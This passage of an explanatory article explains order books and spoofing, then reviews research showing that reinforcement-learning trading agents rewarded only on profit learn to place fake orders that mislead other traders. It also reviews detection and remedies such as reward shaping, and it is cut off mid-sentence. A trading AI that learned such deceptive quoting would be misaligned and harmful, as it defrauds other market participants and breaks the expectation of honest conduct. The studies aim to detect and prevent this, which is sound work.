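# Market manipulation learned by trading algorithms or aimed at them

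## How order books work and how they are manipulated

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, or that pushes a price to an artificial level, so that the manipulator can trade on better terms. It is much older than computers, but programs now decide many of the orders on an exchange, and some of them develop their own strategies by trial and error. A program trained only to make a profit may learn to place misleading orders because they are profitable. If a program reacts predictably to market data, anyone who understands its reactions may also be able to lead it into bad trades.

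### The limit order book

Both possibilities depend on the mechanics of the limit order book, the list of unexecuted offers to buy and sell a security. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015). Here is a small book for an invented share.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
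|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.03 | 900 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 700 |
| Sell | $20.01 (best ask) | 500 |
| Buy | $20.00 (best bid) | 500 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 800 |
| Buy | $19.98 | 600 |

The best bid is the highest price that anyone in the book offers to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. The spread is the gap between them, here one cent. The mid-price is halfway between them, at $20.005.

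Every order in the table is a limit order, which waits in the book at a stated price. A market order trades at once at the best price available. A seller who wants to sell immediately can send a market order and get $20.00 a share. Posting a limit order at $20.01 instead would earn a cent more per share, but the order might never trade.

The exchange ranks waiting orders by price and, at the same price, by time of arrival. Suppose the 500 shares at $20.00 consist of an early buy order for 200 and a later one for 300. A market order to sell 250 shares fills all of the early order and only 50 shares of the later one. A large market order can fill every order at the best price and move on to the next. An order to buy 700 shares takes the 500 at $20.01 and then 200 at $20.02, which leaves the best ask a cent higher. The change in price that a trade causes is called price impact. Part of it is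 temporary and fades as new orders refill the book, and the rest is permanent.

The owner of a limit order can cancel it at any moment before it trades. Cancelling costs almost nothing in most electronic markets (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020, *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*), and traders do it constantly. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) reports order activity in Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. When the two sides of the book were roughly in balance, traders placed about seven new buy limit orders every second and cancelled about six. A market order to buy arrived only once every five or six seconds.

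### Volume imbalance

A trader who can see the book can compare the two queues at its top. The usual measure is

volume imbalance = (volume at the best bid − volume at the best ask) / (volume at the best bid + volume at the best ask)

The imbalance runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the book is buy-heavy, and a value near −1 means it is sell-heavy. In the table, each side has 500 shares, so the imbalance is 0. If a trader adds a buy order for 2,000 shares at $20.00, the imbalance becomes (2,500 − 500) / 3,000 = 0.67.

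Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang count a book as buy-heavy when its imbalance is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. The bid queue has to be more than twice as long as the ask queue to cross the upper threshold, so in the small book an extra buy order for 501 shares would be enough. Real queues are longer. The researchers estimated that it took about 10,154 shares to turn a typical sell-heavy book for Intel shares buy-heavy in October 2017.

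Trading algorithms use this number, which takes only simple arithmetic on public data, because it forecasts the next price move. Gould and Bonart used data from all of 2014 on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks to fit a curve relating imbalance to the probability that the mid-price next goes up. For Microsoft, their coefficients imply an even chance at an imbalance of 0 and about an 84% chance at 0.67. For Google, whose share price was so much higher that a one-cent step was tiny relative to it, the chance at 0.67 is only about 60%.

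The 2023 figures for Apple suggest that traders still act on imbalance in the order book. Market orders to buy arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy, 0.176 when it was neutral and 0.060 when it was sell-heavy. The orders in a buy-heavy book were smaller (62 shares on average, against 111 in a neutral one), but not by enough to cancel the effect. The forecast from this imbalance is partly self-fulfilling. Traders who expect a rise would rather buy now at the ask than wait in the bid queue, and their buying empties the ask queue, which raises the price.

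These numbers are all correlations across ordinary trading. They show why a trader might want to fake the imbalance, but not how the market responds when a trader does.

### A spoof, step by step

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose that in the same book, 200 of the 500 shares on offer at $20.01 belong to a trader who is eager to sell. Nobody is buying at that price. She could sell immediately at $20.00 with a market order, but she wants the extra cent.

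So she posts a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at $20.00, although she does not want them. The imbalance jumps from 0 to 0.67, and programs that read it now forecast a price rise. Some of them send market orders to buy before the price goes up. Those orders fill the sell orders ahead of hers at $20.01, then buy her 200 shares. She then cancels the order for 2,000. She has made $2 more than she would have with the market order, and the buyers have acted on demand that did not exist.

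Two dollars is not much, but a program can repeat the cycle all day in much larger sizes. It can also run the cycle in both directions, buying low and then selling high. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) reproduces a regulator's animation in which the futures trader Michael Coscia does this within about 600 milliseconds.

The spoofer risks having a large sell order fill her fake buy order. If somebody sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares while the fake order stands, she buys 1,000 shares she never wanted. Queue priority protects her a little, because the 500 shares ahead of hers have to trade first.

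### Other forms of manipulation

Spoofing is one of many related manipulative practices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists the practices that EU supervisors use as indicators of manipulation, and it includes most of the terms traders use for them.

*Layering* is spoofing with several orders placed at successive price levels. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) inserts both a single spoof buy order for 100,000 units and a layered stack of buy orders for 50,000 units each, at prices from 1.20 down to 0.96, into cryptocurrency data. The imbalance formula above does not include orders below the best bid, so those orders influence only traders who look further into the book.

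*Pinging* is sending small orders to find orders that others are hiding. Some venues, called dark by traders, accept large orders without displaying them. When a tiny order fills there instantly, its sender can infer that a larger order is probably waiting and trade accordingly.

*Momentum ignition* means starting or strengthening a price trend so that others join it, then using their trades to enter or exit a position at a good price. Its most likely victims are people and programs that follow trends.

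In a *pump-and-dump*, the manipulator buys an asset, drives up its price with more buying or misleading good news, then sells to latecomers.

*Marking the close* is buying or selling to move a reference price, such as the closing or settlement price, when the market sets it. The trades may lose money, but the trader profits from another position whose value depends on the reference price, such as a derivative that pays out only if the share closes above $20. Any other benchmark can be manipulated in the same way.

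The European Commission is revising its list of signs of manipulation. Its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026) would let supervisors look for these signs over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, and single out algorithmic trading as a case where this matters.

Spoofing and layering are quote-based manipulation. The manipulator deceives others with displayed orders and usually hopes those orders never trade. Marking the close is trade-based manipulation. The manipulator actually buys or sells, pays the spread, suffers the price impact and has to earn the money back elsewhere or later. A pump-and-dump is trade-based when the manipulator inflates the price by buying, and momentum ignition can use displayed orders, trades or both. Pinging fits neither category well because it extracts information rather than planting it. Investigators can look for a spoofer's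 cancelled orders, but moving a price with real trades leaves only the trades as evidence.

### Lawful cancelling

Cancelled orders alone are little proof of manipulation. A market maker is a firm that posts buy and sell limit orders at the same time and earns the spread between them. Whenever the price moves, it has to cancel and replace its old orders before somebody trades against a stale price. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) notes that other programs cancel because they are chasing the market price or searching for hidden liquidity.

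*Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) reports bursts of rapid cancellation just before market orders. The paper offers two possible explanations, and the data fit both. The cancellations may be spoofing, or they may come from ordinary traders, such as a buyer who tries a limit order at the bid, loses patience, cancels it and sends a market order.

Under United States law, whether an order is spoofing depends on the trader's intention. Under the federal futures regulator's interpretation, summarised in WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*, an order placed in a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing, even if the trader later cancels it.

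The pattern of orders is an imperfect guide to spotting spoofers. Market makers place orders on both sides of the book and spoofers place most of theirs on one, but a simulated spoofer that Wang trained to resemble a market maker learned to place smaller orders in balanced amounts. The adapted spoofer moved the market less and ran a greater risk that its fake orders would trade. Surveillance at real firms has more basic problems. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, reported that some firms' systems could not detect schemes such as spoofing and layering, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

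### How a program learns from reward

The spoofer described so far is a person who plans the manipulation. Reinforcement learning can produce spoofing that nobody planned. In this kind of training, an agent (here a trading program) adjusts its choices by trial and error to raise a numerical reward.

Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas describe a market-making agent of this sort. The agent bases each decision on its *state*, which consists of the number of shares it holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Its possible *actions* are to post a small or large limit order to buy or sell, send a market order, or do nothing. Its *reward* after each step is the change in its wealth, minus a penalty that grows with the square of its holdings, because a big position is risky. The trained agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "when holding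 shares in a buy-heavy book, post a sell order at the best ask".

Q-learning is one standard way to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q, for every pair of state and action. The number estimates all the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each step the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

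new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Mostly it picks the action with the highest Q. Now and then it picks one at random, because otherwise it would never discover anything.

This example uses invented values in cents per share. The agent needs to sell shares it holds, and the book is neutral. The agent's table gives 0.4 for posting a small sell order and 0.2 for posting a large buy order. By chance, the agent tries the large buy order. Nothing trades, so the reward is 0, but the order makes the book buy-heavy. In that state, the table gives 0.6 for posting a sell order, because buyers arrive faster. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the entry for the large buy order becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.234.

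If the same thing keeps happening, the entry climbs towards 0.54. Once it exceeds 0.4, the agent's policy in a neutral book is to post a large buy order it does not need and then sell into the buying that follows. This is learned manipulation, because it has the form and effect of a spoof but nobody designed it. The agent does not decide to cancel the order, since in the set-up of Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas any order that has not filled by the next step lapses automatically. None of the available actions is manipulative by itself, so the manipulation lies in their sequence.

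A reward based only on profit does not distinguish honest orders from spoof orders. A sale at $20.01 adds the same amount to the agent's wealth whether good news or a fake queue attracted the buyer. An honest trader who bids for 2,000 shares and then changes their mind also sends the exchange the same two messages as a spoofer, an order and a cancellation. The difference is the trader's intent, which profit does not measure. A designer could subtract a penalty for every cancelled order, but that would also penalize honest market making, which consists largely of cancelling orders.

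The worked example assumes that the large order reliably unbalances the book, as Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas also assume in their main model, and that other traders respond to a fake imbalance as they would to a real one. If those traders ignore the imbalance, or if sellers keep filling the large order, the large order's entry in the table may never exceed 0.4, in which case the agent keeps posting honest orders.

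Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether real markets are like the example. The three questions are whether learning algorithms learn to manipulate markets, whether other traders can profitably exploit the predictable reactions of trading algorithms, and who is liable if a program manipulates a market although no person designed it to.

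## Theory: when the most profitable quoting strategy is a spoofing strategy

The Q-learning agent in the worked example spoofed because the invented numbers made spoofing profitable. We can use numbers from real markets to check whether spoofing is profitable there, without training any algorithm. A learning algorithm that works as intended learns the most profitable policy available to it, so if that policy includes spoofing, the algorithm will spoof however it was trained.

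*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) presents a model based on this idea. The newest version, in García Arenas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), loosens one of the main assumptions, narrows the definition of spoofing and adds several extensions.

### The model

A market maker acts at fixed intervals, for example every half-second, and never stops trading. Her algorithm has the same states, actions and reward as the market-making agent in the previous section. Her holdings, q, run from −5 to 5, where a negative q means she has sold shares she does not own. Combined with three imbalance regimes, this gives 33 states.

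There are seven actions when buying and selling count separately. Small limit orders and market orders are for one share.

The penalty in the reward is α times the square of her new holdings, where α is her inventory aversion. Holding one share costs α per step, holding two costs 4α and holding three costs 9α. Write s for the average spread, and p_b and p_a for the chances that a buy order at the bid or a sell order at the ask fills within one step. The expected rewards are then:

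| Action | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Small or large buy order | p_b × s/2 − α [p_b (q+1)² + (1 − p_b) q²] |
| Small or large sell order | p_a × s/2 − α [p_a (q−1)² + (1 − p_a) q²] |
| Market order to buy | −s/2 − α (q+1)² |
| Market order to sell | −s/2 − α (q−1)² |
| Do nothing | −α q² |

A filled limit order earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. Small and large limit orders are in the same row because the model lets at most one share of a large order fill. They differ only in their effect on the book. After a small order, the imbalance changes as it normally would. After a large buy order, the book is buy-heavy at the next step with probability 1 − κ, where κ is the chance that the order fails to tilt it. A large sell order makes the book sell-heavy with the same probability.

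The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of being in a state with imbalance b and holdings q:

V(b, q) = the maximum, over the available actions, of [expected reward + δ × expected V(b′, q′)]

Here b′ and q′ are the imbalance and holdings at the next step, and δ is a discount factor below 1. The Q-learning update in the previous section nudges a table of estimates towards a solution of this equation.

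No single action is a spoof, so spoofing has to be defined as a sequence of actions. In the 2023 paper, Cartea and colleagues define it as a large limit order at one step followed by a limit order on the opposite side at the next. García Arenas calls the sequence quote-based manipulation and adds a condition about holdings. A market maker who holds shares wants to sell some, so the sequence counts if she posts a large *buy* order, the book turns buy-heavy, and she then posts a sell order. For a market maker who is short, the definition is the same, with buying and selling swapped.

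### An example with Apple's numbers

To estimate the chances of a fill, García Arenas took Nasdaq data for April 2023, added an imaginary one-share order to the back of the queue and checked whether the trades that followed would have reached it. For Apple over half a second, the chances were:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order fills | 0.0449 | 0.0579 | 0.0928 |
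| Buy order fills | 0.1121 | 0.0697 | 0.0518 |

Suppose the market maker holds one share, the book is neutral, and the large order always tilts the book. Left alone, a neutral Apple book is sell-heavy half a second later 22% of the time, neutral 55% and buy-heavy 23%. Apple's average spread was 1.168 cents, and each fill earns half of that, 0.584 cents. The table below compares three plans for the next two steps, leaving out discounting and the inventory penalty.

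| Plan | Chance of a fill, first step | Chance of a fill, second step | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sell order, then another | 0.0579 | 0.0631 | 0.071 cents |
| Small buy order, then a small order on whichever side is likelier to fill | 0.0697 | 0.0843 | 0.090 cents |
| Large buy order, then a small sell order | 0.0697 | 0.0928 | 0.095 cents |

The manipulative plan earns the most, about a third more than selling twice. But most of that lead comes from starting with a buy order, which an honest market maker can also do. Faking the imbalance earns only about 5% more than the honest plan that starts by buying.

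The inventory penalty can reverse the ranking, because the large buy order may leave her with two shares instead of one. Over these two steps, selling twice is the better plan once α exceeds about 0.05 cents. The thesis's simulations mostly set α to 0.001 or 0.01 cents.

Spoofing is also a slower way to get rid of the share. Her chance of holding nothing after one second is 8.6% if she spoofs and 11.4% if she posts two sell orders, because the spoof uses the first step for a buy order. The spoofer in the previous section had no such delay, since her real sell order was already in the book when she posted the fake one. The model allows only one action per step, which makes spoofing less useful for selling shares than it would be in practice.

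### When the best policy manipulates

A sell-heavy book is a better place to start the sequence. Apple sell orders have only a 0.0449 chance of filling there, so the market maker gives up little by not selling, and her large buy order has a 0.1121 chance of earning half the spread while it changes the book in her favour. García Arenas proves that the best policy manipulates in this state, for some values of α, if four conditions hold:

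- Sell orders fill most easily in a buy-heavy book and least easily in a sell-heavy one, and buy orders the other way round.
- In a buy-heavy book a sell order is likelier to fill than a buy order, and in a sell-heavy book a buy order is likelier to fill.
- A large order makes the matching tilt likelier at the next step than it would otherwise be, and the other two regimes less likely.
- The chance of selling in a buy-heavy book is close to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one.

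The same conditions guarantee manipulation in a buy-heavy book when the market maker has a short position. In a neutral book, a further inequality determines whether the guarantee applies when she holds shares or when she is short.

The theorem describes the best policy, so it applies to any algorithm that finds that policy. Q-learning provably does so under standard conditions, but real training may not meet them. Random experiments with real orders are expensive, and García Arenas notes that the guarantee of optimal behaviour can fail when several algorithms learn at once.

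The qualification "for some values of α" also matters. When the market maker holds shares, her best action changes in a fixed order as her risk aversion rises: small buy order, large buy order, large sell order, small sell order, market order to sell. Some of these may drop out in a given state. A trader who barely minds risk is happy to buy more, while a very averse one pays half the spread to sell her shares at once. The manipulative buy order is best only for a trader tolerant enough to risk buying another share. García Arenas therefore concludes that the algorithms of more risk-tolerant market makers will manipulate more.

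The thesis also gives a ceiling on α above which manipulation cannot be optimal. For a market maker who holds q shares it is

ceiling = [(p_b − p_a) × s/2 + s/m] / [p_a (2q − 1) + p_b (2q + 1)]

where m is the smallest probability of moving from one imbalance regime to another, or of staying in the same one, when nobody posts a large order. For Apple at half-second steps m is 0.15, and the ceiling for a holder of one share comes to about 31 cents in a buy-heavy book. That is more than fifty times what she earns on a fill. Nobody with such an aversion would make markets at all, so for practical purposes the ceiling rules out nothing.

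The formula is more useful for showing the effect of the spread. With the other numbers fixed, the ceiling is proportional to the spread s, so it reaches zero when the spread does. A spoof helps a trader sell at the ask instead of the bid. If the two prices are nearly the same, she might as well send a market order and be certain of selling.

### Two motives

Surprisingly, the spoofer in the model sometimes wants her fake order to fill. For a market maker who holds two shares of Amazon or Cisco in a sell-heavy book, García Arenas computed the value of the best policy after a large buy order that fills and after one that does not.

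When α is at the lower end of the range where manipulation is optimal, the market maker is better off if her buy order is filled. She has then bought a share at the bid and the book is buy-heavy, so she has a better than usual chance of selling at the ask and earning the whole spread. When α is higher, she is better off without the fill, because she wants to reduce her holdings and placed the large order only to attract buyers.

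The 2023 paper calls both cases spoofing. The thesis reserves that word for the case where the trader does better if the order is not filled, and calls the other case "manipulation for a round-trip trade". Surveillance that looks only for large orders that never trade could miss the round trips.

### The Nasdaq test

García Arenas checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, using time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. The second condition holds in all 18 cases and the first in 17. The first fails for Tesla at one second, where a buy order has a 0.2661 chance of filling in a buy-heavy book and a 0.2660 chance in a neutral one. According to the thesis, the fourth condition fails only for Microsoft at half a second.

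That count looks too generous. Two more cases, Microsoft at one second and Apple at half a second, fail the fourth condition as the thesis states it when tested with the thesis's own probabilities. For Apple, the two probabilities differ by 0.0193, but the condition allows at most 0.0142. Both cases pass a looser version of the condition in a 2024 slide presentation by Cartea and colleagues, so the table may predate the stricter version.

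The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation can be the best policy even when they don't hold. García Arenas also solved for the best policies directly and simulated them. With Apple's half-second numbers and α at 0.01 cents, a market maker who started with no shares produced about 26 manipulative sequences in 50 steps. Manipulation also appeared in simulations with a limited trading day, a trend in the price, three price levels on each side of the book, or large orders that could fill for two shares.

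No algorithm traded on Nasdaq in the "Nasdaq test". The fill rates come from order books that were imbalanced for ordinary reasons, and the calculations assume that a fake order would produce the same rates. The test therefore shows only that an algorithm would manipulate if other traders could not tell fake orders from genuine ones.

### Two market makers

Two algorithms might spoil each other's manipulation by posting large orders on opposite sides. García Arenas paired a market maker whose α was 0.01 cents with one whose α was 0.001 cents. Neither could see the other's holdings. In one set-up, each used a policy it had computed as if it were trading alone. In the other, both started with those policies and kept adjusting them by Q-learning while trading together, until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps.

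Opposing large orders were rare, at most about 5% of the large orders sent. With Amazon's half-second numbers and no starting shares, the two market makers produced about 31 and 33 manipulative sequences in 50 steps when they did not adapt, and 21 and 32 after learning together. When both started with four shares, learning together cut the first market maker's count from 16 to 1 and the second's from 18 to 15. García Arenas interprets this as coordination, in which the first leaves the tilting to the second and trades on the result. The algorithms exchange no messages, but both react to the same public imbalance, so one can profit from a tilt the other has made.

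The thesis also claims that a second market maker reduces manipulation when both start with the same holdings. This claim is doubtful because it relies on a comparison with each market maker trading alone, and the columns of that comparison appear to be out of order. The table reports the count for the first market maker, alone with four shares of Amazon, in more than one column. These counts should match, but the half-second figures are 14.5 in one column and 17.4 in another. If the columns are rearranged so that such duplicates match, the reported drop in the second market maker's manipulation disappears.

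### Spoofing as a deliberate choice, with a fine

An older model, from a 2020 paper by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, treats spoofing as an explicit choice by the trader. An investor has to sell a block of shares within a fixed time, and at every moment she chooses whether to post fake buy orders alongside her real sell orders. She maximizes the cash she raises, minus a penalty for unsold shares and an expected fine for every second she spends spoofing.

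The researchers simulated the sale of 30 Intel shares over five minutes, with market data from October 2017:

| Expected fine per second of spoofing | Sell limit orders filled | Market orders to sell | Shares bought by fake orders | Mean proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $2,999.69 |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $3,006.76 |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $3,011.82 |

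With a fine of 4 cents a second, the investor never spoofs, and her results match those of an investor who cannot. Without a fine, she spoofs most of the time and makes $12.13 more, about 40 cents a share. Five minutes of spoofing at 4 cents a second would cost her $12, about as much as she gains when there is no fine.

The size of the gain is less credible than the direction of the result. Most of the gain comes from a rising price, because the model lets a fake buy-heavy book push the price up just as a real one would. The simulated price ends about 52 cents higher than without spoofing, but the rates of upward and downward price moves that the paper lists for a buy-heavy book imply a rise of at most 31 cents in five minutes.

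The learning algorithm's reward contains no fine, so the algorithm faces the same incentives as the investor in the bottom row. A designer could subtract an expected fine from the reward, but would first have to realise that the algorithm might spoof and find a way to recognise a spoof when it happens. In the 2020 model, spoofing is an explicit choice to which a fine can be attached, whereas the learning algorithm chooses only among seven ordinary actions.

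### Which assumptions matter

In the base model, the large order always tilts the book. The thesis instead lets it fail with probability κ, although its Nasdaq table still sets κ to zero. García Arenas reports that for most of the stocks, the third condition still holds with a failure rate of somewhere between 20% and 50%. For Cisco and Intel, the large order has to work almost every time, because their books rarely swing from one side to the other on their own.

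The assumption that a large order is no riskier than a small one seems harder to defend. The average Apple queue held about 600 shares on each side, so a spoofer would need to order roughly 620 more to make such a book buy-heavy. In the model, only one share of that order can fill, or two in an extension. In a real market, a big market order to sell could leave her with hundreds of shares, and the penalty grows with the square of her holdings. Large fills may be rare, since few sellers send market orders into a buy-heavy book, but the loss from one could outweigh a gain of a few thousandths of a cent.

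Another simplification makes spoofing look less attractive than it is. The market maker cannot cancel strategically, so her large order stays in the book for the whole step and then lapses. A real spoofer can cancel the order as soon as the queue ahead of it gets short. García Arenas left out strategic cancellation to keep the mathematics tractable.

The price in the model is as likely to rise as to fall, whatever the imbalance. García Arenas argues that a temporary price response to fake orders would only make manipulation more profitable. That is plausible for a trader who wants to sell into a book that fake orders have made buy-heavy. But the assumption also makes limit orders in general look more profitable than they are. Buy orders tend to fill when the price is about to fall, and a share bought just before a fall earns less than half the spread. The round-trip motive depends on those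 fills being profitable.

The most consequential assumption is that other traders don't adapt. Fill probabilities stay fixed however often the algorithm posts fake orders, even at 26 sequences in 50 steps. A survey by the Dutch financial regulator confirms that trading firms rely on volume imbalance, but a firm that lost money on the signal every few seconds would presumably stop trusting it. García Arenas concedes that the probabilities may change as others respond, and notes that one can recheck the conditions with the new probabilities. That is true, but it leaves open whether manipulation would persist after others respond.

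In an equilibrium, every trader responds as well as possible to what the others do, so spoofing can occur in one only if no other strategy would earn the spoofer more. Williams and Skrzypacz's *Spoofing in Equilibrium* extends a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, in which a dealer sets prices without knowing which customers are better informed. According to García Arenas's summary, the paper finds that spoofing can occur and persist in equilibrium, and that it makes prices absorb information more slowly, widens spreads and increases volatility. The same summary reports that Canadian share data support the predictions about information and volatility but give no strong sign of wider spreads.

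Spoofing could plausibly persist if some large orders are honest. Traders who ignored every large order would lose real information, so they may do better to trust the book somewhat and accept that they will sometimes be fooled. Their caution would still make spoofing less profitable. The equilibrium result therefore counters the objection that spoofing must make itself ineffective, but it does not support the fill rates in the learning model, which are those of a market where traders trust the book completely. Simulations in which a learning agent trades against other programs, such as Byrd's in the next section, can test how those programs respond to spoofing instead of assuming a response.

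The 2023 definition of manipulation depends only on the sequence of two actions, so an honest market maker who wants to buy 600 shares, fails, and then offers one for sale as the book changes would meet it. García Arenas has a good reply within the model, where a large order earns exactly what a small one does, so the only possible reason to choose the large one is its effect on other traders. But on a real exchange, a trader may post a large order because she wants a lot of shares, so the order's size does not prove manipulation.

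Testing whether a fill would raise or lower the policy's value comes closer to the legal idea of an order that the trader does not want to execute. An investigator with access to a trained algorithm could in principle run this test on its value estimates. The test could show that the algorithm does better when the order goes unfilled, but not that anyone at the firm knew or wanted this.

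## Simulated markets: learning agents that discover spoofing

In García Arenas's model, the chance that an order fills stays the same however often the market maker spoofs. Simulated markets don't make that assumption. The other traders are programs that place their own orders, and a fake order is profitable only if it changes what they do. But a researcher writes those programs and decides what the learning agent can see and do, so these choices may partly determine the result.

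### Spoofing as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader that holds two kinds of futures contract in a rising market and wants to reach a target portfolio. The possible portfolios are squares on a small grid, and the trader moves between them by buying or selling a contract. It cannot reach one square because nobody is offering the contract needed to get there.

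Each honest move has a manipulative version. A manipulative purchase represents a whole spoof, which consists of a large fake sell order, its cancellation and a purchase at a better price. In the model, the manipulative purchase moves the obstacle to another square.

Most moves subtract 1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the target adds 1. The researchers found the best policy by value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation from the known rules, so the agent does not learn by trial and error. In most squares, a manipulative move was at least as good as any honest one. From one square, the agent needs four honest moves to reach the target but only two if it spoofs.

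Raising the penalty for every manipulative move to 4.53 made honest moves best everywhere. This figure depends on the lengths of the honest route, which takes four moves, and the route with a spoof, which takes two. If the target gives a reward of 1 at every later step, with a discount factor of 0.95, reaching it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The honest route is then worth 12.58, and the route with a spoof is worth 17.10 minus the penalty. The honest route is therefore better once the penalty exceeds 4.52. A smaller penalty would be enough on a grid where the honest route was a shorter detour.

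Making the spoof unreliable worked less well. Spoofing remained among the best moves in some squares even when it shifted the obstacle only one time in ten, though mostly in squares where an honest move in the same direction was just as good. The researchers also modelled pinging, using a trader that is uncertain where hidden orders are, and eliminated it by raising its cost to 4.91.

These results show when a trader who already knows how to spoof will choose to do it. The researchers say they picked a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and that it might not be optimal on a more complex grid. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make the same criticism more directly, saying that the model assumes the manipulation mechanism and the agent does not learn it.

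### Byrd's market

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, took the ready-made spoof away. He used an open-source market simulator with three kinds of trader:

- 500 zero-intelligence traders, which bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the share's value.
- 500 value traders, which buy when the price is below their private estimate and sell when it is above.
- 10 imbalance traders, which predict short-term price moves from the order book.

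Only the imbalance traders read the book, so only they can fall for a fake order directly.

Byrd first checked that spoofing is profitable in this market. He wrote a spoofer that buys shares, then keeps large buy orders slightly below the best bid without letting them trade. When the price has risen, it sells its shares and cancels the fake orders. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, 200 of them with the spoofer in an honest mode, and varied the size of the fake orders and their distance from the best bid. The distance made no difference within the range he tested. Small orders drew less of a response from the imbalance traders and earned the spoofer less. On average, the spoofer made $88,985 a day.

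These runs also gave Byrd labelled examples of spoofing, which real market data rarely provide because orders there are anonymous. He cut the record of orders and cancellations into 2,611,707 sequences of 20 actions each. About 3.2% came from the spoofer, and he trained neural networks to tell these from the rest. The network he chose takes a trader's last 20 actions and outputs a number Θ between 0 and 1, where 1 means spoofing. In a test on about half a million sequences, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms.

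The task was probably much easier than it would be on an exchange. The network uses only whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it concerns buying or selling. The first of these was almost enough by itself. Byrd's list of traders includes no market makers, so the network never had to distinguish their honest cancellations from a spoofer's.

### A profit-seeking agent learns to spoof

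Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. It sees up to seven true-or-false facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether the price looks cheap, whether selling now would meet its profit target and whether it has orders waiting. It has six actions:

- buy a fixed number of shares at once
- post a buy order slightly below the current price
- cancel that order and post a fresh one
- cancel all waiting orders
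- sell all its shares
- do nothing

The agent's reward is its profit or loss in dollars each time it sells its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange, with no separate term for spoofing.

Before training anything, Byrd wrote two fixed policies with these actions. The honest one made $517 a day and the spoofing one made $48,627, so he knew the agent could make money either way, but almost a hundred times more by spoofing.

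Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days, so a learning agent can profit in this market without spoofing. Byrd describes it as an agent that cannot cancel orders, but it also cannot post buy orders that wait in the book, so the comparison does not show which of the two abilities matters.

The unrestricted agent trained for 10 simulated days, and Byrd measured its profit over another 10. He repeated this with different sizes for its waiting buy orders:

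| Shares in each waiting buy order | Agent's mean daily profit | Mean daily result of an imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|
| None (restricted agent) | $405 | −$1,776 |
| 750 | $23,644 | −$118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | −$293,520 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | −$499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | −$546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | −$614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |

With orders of 1,000 to 2,000 shares, the agent earned more than Byrd's hand-written spoofer. The recognizer's output averaged 0.755 for this agent, 0.842 for the fixed spoofing policy and almost exactly 0 for the restricted agent. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to spoof, by which he means that its orders produced a high output from the recognizer. The recognizer measures the pattern of orders, not intent.

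The agent collects very little of what its victims lose. Byrd's figures are averages per trader, and they add up to roughly zero once multiplied by the number of traders of each kind. With orders of 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent took less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, which were not trying to exploit anyone. These traders more likely gained because the misled imbalance traders kept trading with them at bad prices than because, as Byrd suggests, the imbalance traders could no longer exploit them. Byrd's explanation can account for only a little of the gain, because the imbalance traders as a group were already losing money in the honest runs.

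The agent also had rare but very large losses, probably when its fake orders traded by accident. Even with these losses, which García Arenas's model rules out, spoofing in Byrd's market was far more profitable on average.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Byrd used the recognizer to steer the agent away from spoofing while it learned. His first method, reward shaping, shrinks the reward for a profitable sale when the agent's recent actions look like spoofing:

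shaped reward = reward × (1 − Θ)

If Θ is 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $100. Losses still count in full.

The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Without guidance, the agent picks an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so higher-valued actions are likelier. With reranking, it adds each candidate action to its recent history, asks the recognizer for the resulting Θ, and uses

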